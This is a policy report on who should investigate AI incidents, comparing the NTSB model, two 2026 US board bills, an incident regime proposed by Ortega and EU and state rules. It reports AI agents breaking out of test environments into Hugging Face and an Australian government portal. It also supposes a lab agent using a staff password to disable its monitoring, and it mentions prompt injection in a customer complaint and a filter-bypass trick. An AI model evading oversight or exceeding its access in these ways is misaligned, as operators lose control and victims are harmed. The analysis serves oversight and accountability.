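# Independent investigation of AI incidents across developers and deployers

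## How accident investigation works, and who makes and runs frontier AI

Accident investigators find out why a technical system failed so that the same failure does not happen again. Governments have permanent bodies to do this in aviation, rail and shipping. The United States has no such body for artificial intelligence (AI). AI agents are models that act through software tools. When they get out of a test environment and into live systems, the company behind them largely investigates and reports the breach itself, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Critics see this as a conflict of interest.

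Who should find out why an AI system went wrong, and can anyone do so when a few firms make the technology and thousands of organisations use it? Two bills from autumn 2026 would create an independent board to investigate. Senator Edward Markey's bill, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, provides for a five-member board with subpoena power but no power to regulate. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the other. Two other proposals are to give the job to a regulator that can order changes, or to leave it with the firms that build the models and have them invite outside reviewers. The obvious template for an independent board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

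### How the NTSB investigates an accident

Five Board members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, head the NTSB. The agency must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. In other modes of transport, it investigates only some accidents. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) lists which kinds, including rail accidents that involve a passenger train, pipeline accidents that kill someone or do substantial damage, and select highway crashes. Criteria like these are a selection rule that determines which reported events get a full investigation.

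The operator of a civil aircraft must immediately notify the nearest NTSB office of an accident, under the notification rules in the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations. The operator must also report certain serious incidents, such as a flight control malfunction, even if nobody was hurt. NTSB managers responsible for aviation then decide whether to launch an investigation, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. For a major accident, they send a "go team". The NTSB tells participants that the team's purpose is to get investigators to the scene quickly and assemble the expertise that a complex accident demands. One Board member travels with the team as its spokesperson, according to the NTSB (2024).

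The NTSB does not investigate crimes, so if an event proves to be one, the local police or the FBI takes the lead. That division would be hard to apply to AI, since an agent that breaks into another firm's servers does what a criminal hacker does, possibly without any person having intended it.

Investigators gather flight logs, maintenance records and interviews, and examine the wreckage. Under the U.S. Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, as it stood around 1990, they could enter property where an accident had happened and inspect relevant records. The Board could subpoena witnesses and evidence, and a court could punish refusal as contempt. The Board also had sole authority to decide which tests to do, who ran them and who watched.

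The NTSB's small staff cannot have expertise on every engine and signalling system, so under its party system, the firms and agencies involved in an accident supply technical people to the investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is automatically a party to aviation cases. The NTSB chooses the other parties, and its document *The Party System* sets the conditions: a party must bring expertise that the investigation needs, it may not send lawyers, and its people report to the NTSB. A major aviation case can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's older *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Under this system, the manufacturer of a part may help to examine it, which is an evident conflict of interest.

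The specialists work in groups. Each group's chairman writes a factual report, the parties in the group check its accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file, the docket. Business Jet Traveler adds that the factual report draws no conclusion about the cause. After that, NTSB staff alone reconstruct the sequence of events and draft the final report, though the parties may submit proposed findings, which also go into the docket. In larger cases, the Board's five members then debate the draft at a public meeting, where the parties cannot interact with them, and vote on the "probable cause", their formal conclusion about what caused the accident. In other cases, a senior manager approves the report under delegated authority. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months.

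The last step is to issue safety recommendations, which are formal proposals for change. The NTSB may address them to a regulator, a manufacturer, a state or a company. Recipients may refuse a recommendation, but NTSB staff stay in touch with them and track what they do.

### Why the NTSB left the Department of Transportation

According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress first gave the job of investigating air crashes to the Department of Commerce in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and meant it to be independent, but placed it inside the new Department of Transportation, which was to handle its budget and personnel services. That department also contained the FAA, whose rules or air traffic controllers might have helped cause a crash the NTSB was investigating.

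According to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), the arrangement went wrong within a few years. In October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked the Board to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication. They objected to a forthcoming report that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 midair collision that killed more than 80 people. The Board refused. In 1973 an Assistant Secretary of Transportation told the Board's chairman, John Reed, that the administration would "discipline" Republican members if the annual report contained unwelcome material. The committee also heard that the Board had hired a political friend of the administration, a man with no background in transport safety, as a consultant at $100 a day.

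Reed disputed part of this in his letter to the committee. He wrote that the threat concerned only whether the Board belonged in the department, and that the official had later told him to ignore it. William Haley, a Board member whom Reed had called to his office, remembered a broader message, that the Board should also avoid criticising the FAA in public. But Haley also stated firmly that nobody in the administration had tried to influence his decision on any accident report. The committee had good evidence of pressure but cited no finding that had changed because of it. It still wanted the Board out of the department, because it held that the appearance of independence mattered as much as actual independence.

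Congress agreed, declaring in the 1974 Act that no federal agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The NTSB became a separate agency on 1 April 1975. Other provisions protect this independence by limiting each party to three of the Board's five seats and requiring the Board to send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the president.

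What Congress did not give the Board was the power to command. The NTSB may not regulate transport or start enforcement action. In aviation the FAA writes and enforces the rules, and the NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* puts the division. Nor can it fine an airline for breaking a safety rule. (Its investigation procedures do have a section headed "Civil penalties", listed in Counsel Stack's *Investigation Procedures*, so it would be too strong to claim that the NTSB has nothing to do with fines of any kind.)

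It also conducts no-fault investigations, which look for causes without assigning legal blame or liability. Under the federal rule, reprinted in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the proceedings have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame".

### Reporting, investigating and regulating

Aviation law distinguishes three jobs that are easy to confuse in discussions of AI: collecting reports, investigating causes, and making or enforcing rules.

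Collecting reports means being notified of events and counting them. In AI, the events to report are incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or takes significant actions it was not authorised to take. A reporting scheme may also cover near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. A large number of reports can show that one kind of failure is becoming more common, but they seldom show why, because whoever files a report usually knows only part of what happened.

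Accident investigation is slow and covers relatively few cases. Much of it is root-cause analysis, which means tracing an event back to the technical and organisational conditions that made it possible. An enforcement officer has the narrower task of establishing whether somebody broke a rule. An aircraft may crash because the rules were bad, even though everyone followed them. A regulator that investigates its own field would then have to conclude that it was itself at fault.

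One body can do more than one of these jobs. The NTSB investigates aviation accidents, receives notifications of them and keeps the official census. It also has a judicial role, hearing appeals against FAA penalties. According to ExecutiveGov, Markey's proposed board would combine investigation with a voluntary, anonymised scheme for reporting near misses. Both designs leave rule-making to others.

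### Developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one costs so much that only a few firms, called developers, do it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model produces useful output. Further training shapes how the model answers and acts. Anyone who has the weights can run and examine the model.

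A developer can give other people access to a model in two ways. It can serve the model through an interface, where the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and a customer's software sends in text and gets text back. The developer can then see some or all of the traffic, depending on its contracts, and can replace the model with a new version. Or it can release the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or recall the weights.

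A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product, service or internal work. Deployers rarely use the model as supplied. They write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and they connect data such as policy documents and customer records. They also supply tools, which are programs the model can call to look something up or carry out an action, and set permissions, which determine what those tools may do without a person's approval. Sometimes a software vendor sells the deployer a finished agent, in which case the deployer may never have read the agent's instructions.

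A few manufacturers make large aircraft and many airlines fly them, much as a few developers make frontier AI models and many deployers use them. But an airline flies the aircraft much as the manufacturer delivered it, and the FAA has certified both the aircraft and the airline. A deployer builds part of the AI system itself and can change that part in an afternoon by editing a paragraph of instructions.

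### One wrong refund

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a customer-service agent on a developer's model, which it accesses through the interface. The retailer's policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery. On 20 October the agent refunds $180 for a coffee machine delivered on 10 August, 71 days earlier. The agent has also been paying other late claims.

The fault may lie in the model. Suppose the developer replaced it the week before with a version that complies more often when a customer claims that a manager has already approved an exception. The retailer changed nothing. Any other deployer with a similar agent is exposed to the same fault, and only the developer can correct it at the source.

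The cause may instead lie in the retailer's set-up. Last Christmas somebody added a 90-day holiday policy to the documents the agent consults, and nobody removed it. The model applied that policy correctly, and a better model would also have paid the refund. Deleting one file solves the problem, and the developer has nothing to fix.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the error comes from the combination. The retailer's order system writes a delivery date of 10 August as 10/08. The model reads it as 8 October, twelve days before the claim, and approves the refund. Human clerks had read that screen correctly for years, and the model passes the developer's tests on dates with the month spelled out. Each system works in the conditions its owner checked, and the error appears only when the two are used together.

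All three explanations would produce the same payment record, so an investigator needs the logs to choose between them. These are the stored records of the system's inputs, outputs and tool calls and, where anyone keeps it, the model's written reasoning. From them, the investigator could see whether the customer claimed an approval, which policy the software fetched and what date the order system returned. The next step is to rerun the conversation with one change at a time: using the previous model version, removing the old policy from the folder, or writing out the month in the date. Because a model's output can vary between identical runs, the investigator has to repeat each variant many times and compare how often it produces the wrong refund.

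The retailer can test the policy file and the date format by itself. It cannot test the previous model version if the developer has withdrawn that version, and it cannot see whether other retailers' agents are making the same mistake. The developer may be able to check both, but it does not know the retailer's refund rules or who maintains the policy folder.

Small changes to the story would also move it into another category. If a clerk had stopped the payment before the money left, the event would have been a near miss. If the agent had reached a spending limit and used a staff account to raise it without being instructed to, the event could have been a control incident. The US federal guidance, which uses the full name "super intelligence control incident", defines this category as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

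Root-cause analysis would look beyond the date format and the stale file to the refund tool, which paid whatever the agent requested. If the tool had compared the true delivery date with the 30-day limit, it would have blocked the payment in all three versions of the story. Congress allowed for findings of more than one cause in 1974, when it told the NTSB to determine the "cause or probable cause or causes" of an accident. An investigator could recommend that the retailer add the check and that the developer train the model to query ambiguous dates, but either could refuse.

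## The case for an independent investigation board

If the retailer investigated its wrong refund alone, it would have a reason to blame the developer's model, just as the developer would have a reason to blame the retailer's date format. Either could do so without lying, by checking the part of the system it controls, finding that it worked as designed, and stopping there.

Supporters of an independent board argue that the same thing happens on a larger scale when an AI agent breaks into someone's servers. The firm that built the agent has money and legal claims at stake in the published account. The agencies that oversee the firm may have set a bad rule or ignored a warning. On this view, the public will get a full account only from a body that is neither the firm nor the regulator.

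### What a candid firm risks

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that frontier developers give access to some outsiders, such as METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study how AI models behave, but that the developer sets the scope, terms and time allowed. A reviewer who gets one week of logs can report accurately on that week and still miss the cause if it was a decision made a month earlier. Senator Markey complains that "the public is learning critical details piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

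That incentive problem is partly commercial, since customers may leave a firm whose agents attack other people's computers. The legal part is becoming more specific. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced an AI Agent Accountability Act that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards on it (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

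Suppose that bill were law and, after a breach, a developer found a message from an engineer warning that the test environment would not hold the new model. An accident investigator would want to publish the message and find out why nobody acted on it, while a prosecutor would want it as proof that the firm knew. The firm's lawyers would probably advise leaving it out of any voluntary report. Hawley argues that liability gives companies every incentive to keep their products safe. That may be true before a breach, but afterward liability also gives them a reason to disclose less.

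Ten House members from both parties made a related point in a letter to House leaders on 15 September. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* quotes their warning that Congress cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Yet much of their evidence came from METR and Redwood Research's review of the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, had let the reviewers see its material. The lawmakers also noted that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Because OpenAI could not have hidden a breach it had not noticed, the delay is evidence of weak monitoring but little evidence of secrecy. The letter better supports a narrower charge, that developers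 choose which events outsiders examine and how closely, and nobody outside can tell how typical the published cases are.

OpenAI confirmed on 23 September that its agents had broken into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. The breach happened in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. An independent board could not have acted before August, because nobody knew about the breach. But a duty to tell an outside body promptly could have shortened the period after that when, on Albanese's account, OpenAI knew and the government did not.

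### Where regulators may share in the failure

An investigator separate from the firms could still be part of a regulator. In aviation, the investigator is separate from both the airlines and the regulator. The FAA's attempt in 1970 to revise accident reports shows why separation from the regulator matters.

Even without an equivalent of the FAA for AI, the US government could have something to hide after an AI incident, because several federal agencies already make decisions that could play a part in one. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two models from the developer Anthropic because of their hacking abilities, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to patch the riskiest software flaws first. If an AI agent entered a federal network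 through a flaw that an agency had left until later under that order, the order would be among the causes.

Government agencies also deploy AI, and not always carefully. ExecutiveGov cites an inspector general's review of the Department of Agriculture, which found that 73 of the department's 82 identified AI uses lacked authorisation to operate and were missing from its cybersecurity tracking system. The inspector general's office is part of the department, so the finding is some evidence that an internal watchdog can embarrass its own agency. But the finding concerned paperwork, and no one had yet suffered a breach for which the department might have to answer.

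Opponents of new AI rules have made an argument that strengthens this part of the case. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a House Oversight Committee hearing of 2 December at which Republicans and industry groups argued that regulators underuse their existing powers. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act more aggressively. If he is right, some agency had the power to prevent harm and did not use it. A full account of an incident would have to include that failure, and the agency concerned would be a poor choice to write it.

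Chilson made a better argument against a board at the same hearing. The Hugging Face breach and others like it, he said, "trace back to human decisions". People designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and the law can require them to take reasonable care. If the causes are that plain, courts and enforcement agencies can deal with them, and an investigation board would add delay.

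A legal case can end before anyone has explained what happened. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, people are criminally liable only if they specifically intended to access a computer without authorisation. In many of the reported breaches, no person asked the agent to hack anything. A prosecutor who finds no intent has no case and no duty to publish what went wrong. Chilson and METR have both attributed the breaches partly to companies deliberately lowering their guardrails during tests. Doing so may be a sensible way to measure what a model can do, or it may be careless, and this could differ from one breach to the next. A civil court would examine that question only if somebody sued, and only as far as the claim required.

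The disagreement depends largely on how much people already know about the causes. Anyone who thinks badly secured test environments caused all the breaches will see little use for a board. The case for one is stronger if the causes lie in how several firms train, test and supervise agents, because no single lawsuit would compare those firms' practices.

### From faulty algorithms to cyberattacks

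The idea of an investigation board for software dates from 2016, when Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board. He was worried about faulty and biased algorithms in general, and wanted independent experts to review them before use, monitor them in operation and analyse their failures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, later published papers on how to collect reports of AI incidents, which investigators would need to find incidents to investigate.

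Official proposals were narrower. President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity called for review boards modeled on the NTSB to investigate significant breaches, an idea Senator Mark Warner had promoted, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ran a Cyber Safety Review Board, which DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written into law while keeping it inside the department. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board in January 2024, with the transcript titled *The Cyber Safety Review Board: Expectations, Outcomes, and Enduring Questions* (2024).

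Both bills of autumn 2026 take the cybersecurity approach. Shneiderman's board could have examined a program that wrongly refused people loans, but a board for cyber incidents would have no obvious reason to, since nobody broke into anything.

### The two bills

Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. No more than three board members could come from one party, the same limit as at the NTSB. Besides attacks, the board would study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Examining oversight matters most for the argument about regulators, because the board could then name an agency's failure as part of the cause. The board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability", in the bill's words as quoted by Johnson.

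Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, a DHS agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would review significant cyber incidents affecting US organisations, identify their root causes and recommend ways to prevent more of them. Like Markey's board, it could not regulate, enforce rules or assign liability.

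AI agents were one of several concerns for the House sponsors. DiMolfetta reported on the bill under a headline about a series of tech outages, and Luttrell described cyber as the next phase of warfare.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent federal body that coordinates with the Secretary of Commerce | Inside CISA, part of DHS |
| Appointment | President appoints five members for five-year terms; Senate confirms them; at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest; method of appointment not reported |
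| Trigger | Major cyber incidents; procedure for opening a case not reported | Majority vote of the board, under published selection criteria |
| Scope | Federal systems and critical infrastructure (Johnson); also other non-federal systems (ExecutiveGov); near misses, systemic weaknesses, gaps in oversight | Major cyber incidents affecting US organisations, including attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism |
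| Compulsory powers | Subpoenas for witnesses and evidence | Rules on access to information; no subpoena power reported |
| Publication | Public reports with findings and recommendations | Published selection criteria and regular congressional oversight; publication of reports not reported |
| Staff | Engineers, malware analysts, digital forensics experts | Not reported |

CISA is a questionable place to house an investigator. Two of the three companion bills to the ROOT CAUSE Act would give CISA more responsibility for the systems the board might investigate. The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help federal agencies secure their AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov. The SECURE IT Act would write into law DHS's role overseeing security in the information technology sector, which DHS would exercise through CISA. If Congress passed the whole package and an agent then escaped its limits on a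 federal network, investigators housed in CISA would have to judge CISA's own guidance. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to end a similar conflict.

The companion BRIDGE AI Act could help with staffing at CISA, which has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to House Democrats cited in MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. The bill would let CISA pilot a scheme to bring in AI specialists from universities, national laboratories and private companies. Specialists on loan from private companies would bring back some of the conflict of interest that a board should remove, unless the bill's conflict rules kept them off cases involving their employers.

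Markey's board fits the argument for independence much better, though its coordination with the Secretary of Commerce needs explaining. Commerce has already restricted access to particular models. Coordination could mean only sharing information, which would do little harm. But if the secretary could delay a report or influence which cases the board investigates, the bill would recreate part of the problem Markey wants to solve.

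The NTSB's members cannot vote against investigating an embarrassing air crash, but under the ROOT CAUSE Act a majority of the board could decline any case. The board would need some filter because American organisations suffer so many intrusions. Published criteria would at least let Congress and the press ask why it had declined a case that met them.

Neither bill, according to these accounts, would require developers to notify the investigator of an incident, as aircraft operators must, but other bills could create a similar duty. One, as Capitol Releases describes it, would require developers of designated models to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. OpenAI learned of the Australian breach in August, so if a similar duty had covered it, the company would have had to report it by 7 September at the latest, three days before Albanese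 says his government heard. However, the report would have gone to the US government, and officials there would still have had to tell the Australian government.

A bipartisan House bill for an AI "kill switch", which Lieu promoted, would send reports to DHS instead and require companies to preserve model weights and other forensic records for investigators. Congress could pair the Commerce reports with Markey's board and the DHS reports with the board inside CISA. If it passed a reporting bill and a board bill that named different departments, the reports might go to an office with no investigators, and the investigators might have to learn about incidents from the news.

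Neither board bill appears to have gone further than introduction by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The House was in recess in the weeks before the midterm elections, and the ROOT CAUSE Act was introduced only after them. At the December hearing, Democrats on the Oversight Committee promised investigations of AI companies and new rules from January. That might help a board, or it might draw attention to proposals with penalties, such as the SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks and fine those that do not. The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties. It also requires little of the companies, which may be part of its appeal.

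### What each board could investigate

A board with strong powers could still lack authority over the event that people want explained. Four cases test each bill's scope. The answers are based on short descriptions of that scope, and the precise definitions in a final law could change them.

Whether Markey's board could investigate a breach of a private platform such as Hugging Face depends on which description of the bill is more accurate. According to Johnson, the board would review hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power, water and finance. A site for sharing AI models does not plainly qualify, but the government treats information technology as a critical sector, so lawyers could argue it either way. ExecutiveGov describes a broader remit over non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure.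 That wording gives infrastructure priority but would still let the board review breaches of other private systems.

Markey's bill followed a run of breaches by AI agents, so it would be odd if it didn't cover the best known of them. A sentence in the final text could settle whether it does. The ROOT CAUSE Act clearly covers the attack because it affected Hugging Face, an American company. The board could investigate if a majority considered the attack significant enough.

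**A breach of a foreign government site.** The Australian portal would probably fall outside both. It is neither a US federal system nor American infrastructure, and American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise. Markey's board might still be able to study a systemic weakness that the breach exposed, if the weakness also threatened American systems. It could then subpoena OpenAI, but it probably couldn't compel Australian officials to hand over the portal's records. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, someone could argue that the breach affected a US organisation because OpenAI is one, but that phrase most naturally refers to the victim.

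Aviation addresses this problem through an international convention. The country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft may send a representative with technical advisers. The equivalent for an AI breach would be an Australian inquiry joined by American investigators who could obtain evidence from the developer. Neither bill, as reported, provides for that. The omission is serious because developers serve users worldwide from a few countries, and the victim's government may have no power over the firm that holds the logs.

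Suppose an agent in a developer's laboratory finds a staff password, uses it without permission to switch off its monitoring software, and then finishes its assigned task without touching anything else. Nobody loses money or data, but the event is still an incident, and perhaps a control incident, because the agent compromised its operator's oversight.

Markey's bill covers near misses but probably would not cover this case. Johnson describes near misses under the bill as unauthorised hacks by agents that were "narrowly averted", and the laboratory agent was not about to hack anyone. The voluntary reporting scheme covers events that could have disrupted critical communications or commerce systems or exposed sensitive information. An agent that stayed inside one laboratory may not have come close to doing any of these. The case would fit easily if the agent had started scanning a power company's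 network before an engineer stopped it.

The ROOT CAUSE Act looks even less promising, since accounts of it refer to "major" or "significant" incidents and do not mention near misses. It would almost certainly not cover the laboratory event. A safety investigator would regret that, because a harmless monitoring failure leaves the same kind of evidence as a harmful one, and the developer has fewer legal reasons to withhold that evidence.

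Neither bill would cover the retailer's refund agent, whichever of the three explanations turned out to be right. Nobody gained unauthorised access to a computer, so there was no cyber incident to investigate, however much harm the agent did. The bills also wouldn't cover a hospital's chatbot that told patients the wrong dose of a medicine, unless a hacker had tampered with it. A federal agency's chatbot that misinformed people about their benefits would be excluded too, even though it ran on a federal system.

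A security failure could bring a deployer within a board's remit. If a customer hid instructions in a complaint, and the refund agent followed them and sent out other customers' addresses, the event would be a data breach. The board inside CISA could in principle investigate it, and so could Markey's on ExecutiveGov's broader description, though both would probably consider one retailer's leak too small. A weakness that hundreds of deployers shared because they used the same model would be a better candidate. Markey's board could study it as a systemic vulnerability if someone had noticed that the small leaks had a common cause.

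## The case for investigation by a regulator that can order changes

Suppose Markey's board discovered that hundreds of deployers were leaking customers' addresses because of one weakness in the model they all used. It could recommend that the developer retrain the model. The developer could reply that retraining would make the model worse at other work, and the leaks would continue while the two sides argued.

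When an airline refuses an NTSB recommendation, the FAA can make it compulsory or ground the aircraft. No US agency has similar general authority over AI models, so a board modeled on the NTSB would have no regulator to enforce its recommendations. On the regulatory view, one agency should therefore be able to obtain the facts about an incident and order changes in response.

Speed is another reason to let the investigator order changes. A developer might replace a faulty model several times before a board working at the NTSB's pace had finished. A developer that serves a model through an interface can change it for every customer at once, so an order could take effect much sooner than a repair to a fleet of aircraft.

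Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders in September that companies' voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The groups asked for standards and audits and did not discuss accident investigation, but their letter reflects the same distrust of advice that companies are free to reject.

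A regulator needs good evidence that a model is dangerous before making a company switch it off. Requiring a particular change to the model or its safeguards takes a root-cause analysis, because the regulator has to know what went wrong. Most American proposals are much stronger on switching models off than on working out what to change.

### Ortega's incident regime

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a detailed, legally binding scheme for frontier models that developers have released to the public. It covers only extreme threats, such as attacks on the power grid, help with biological weapons, and loss of control over an AI system.

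In the "preparatory phase", before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. To support a claim that the model cannot help novices find software flaws, for instance, the developer might compare novices who use it with novices who work alone. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found someone using it to plan an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack never took place.

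This definition is the most original part of the scheme. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" various harms. Ortega objects that a developer's staff may be unable to judge plausibility quickly during, say, an attack on a water plant when nobody on call understands water plants. With a list of written claims, staff can check the event against the list.

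A developer could reduce the number of reportable incidents by claiming as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness he wanted to remove, because almost any criminal use of the model might weaken them, and he doesn't say how much evidence that would take.

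The "rapid response phase" would begin when the developer discovers an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency what had happened, what the effects were and what it had done about them. The agency would then coordinate containment, for example by warning electricity companies. Laboratories already have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when a genetically engineered organism escapes, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on severity.

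In the "hardening defenses" phase, an "intelligence-gathering authority" would let the agency obtain documents and test results, use the model extensively and examine some of its internal workings. A "security-strengthening authority" would let it require changes from every developer with a similar weakness, whereas a lawsuit against one developer would not bind the others.

Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer notices, checks its national security case, and phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, when the danger is over, the agency's investigators obtain the full log of the criminal's requests and the model's reasoning. They find that he used a new trick to get past the filter meant to block harmful requests, and they run variations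 of his input to see which parts made the trick work. The agency then orders developers to cover this kind of email attack in their national security cases and to test their models against a new set of similar tricks before release.

His comparisons with other industries only partly support putting both powers in one agency. The best precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigates accidents and also writes the rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. It was slower after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. It began a research programme, which led to new fire-safety rules in 1980. Aviation, another of his examples, divides the powers between agencies. The FAA, which did not conduct the investigation, raised the minimum flying experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours in 2013, four years after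 the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. In these examples, an agency with both powers can take as long to change the rules as two agencies that divide them.

The scheme would also have missed the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were running in an internal test and Ortega deals with models after public release. He says developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. He does not address whether a government agency would have the technical capacity for such investigations, though the email example depends on investigators who can take apart a filter and build new tests from what they find.

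### What European law provides

Parts of such a regime already exist in the European Union, whose AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The "provider" of either is the organisation that puts it on the market, which is normally the developer for a model but may be a software vendor for a finished system.

Article 73 of the Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or control safety components. The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) in the country where it happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers do not have to report near misses under this article.

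The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to send the authority the results of its investigation. The authority can demand documents under other powers, but it may not know which ones to request if it does not know what the provider found.

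These duties will have little practical effect for some time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that many agents will not count as high-risk at all. In one of its examples, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but they came from a series of bad decisions rather than one error, and an agent with the same faults might control something more valuable. The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules as well.

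Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No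 American bill gives an agency as wide a range of options, from having a model repaired to having it switched off.

Two authorities could end up splitting an investigation when a case involves both a system and its model. Suppose a Spanish bank's loan agent, built by a software vendor on another company's model, starts rejecting applicants from one ethnic group. The Spanish authority would oversee the vendor's system and the AI Office would oversee the model. If the fault came from the combination, like the retailer's date format, neither authority might see enough of the evidence to find it. The AI Office can supervise both layers when the same company provides the model and the system, but this excludes the many agents that vendors build on someone else's model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention. They also doubt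 that governments have the necessary expertise and money.

### State laws

California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

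The definition in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. It must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception materially increases such a risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke deception. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might therefore not be reportable.

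The California office receives reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. But the office lacks most of the powers of an investigating regulator. The Act does not authorise it to examine a model or order a repair.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

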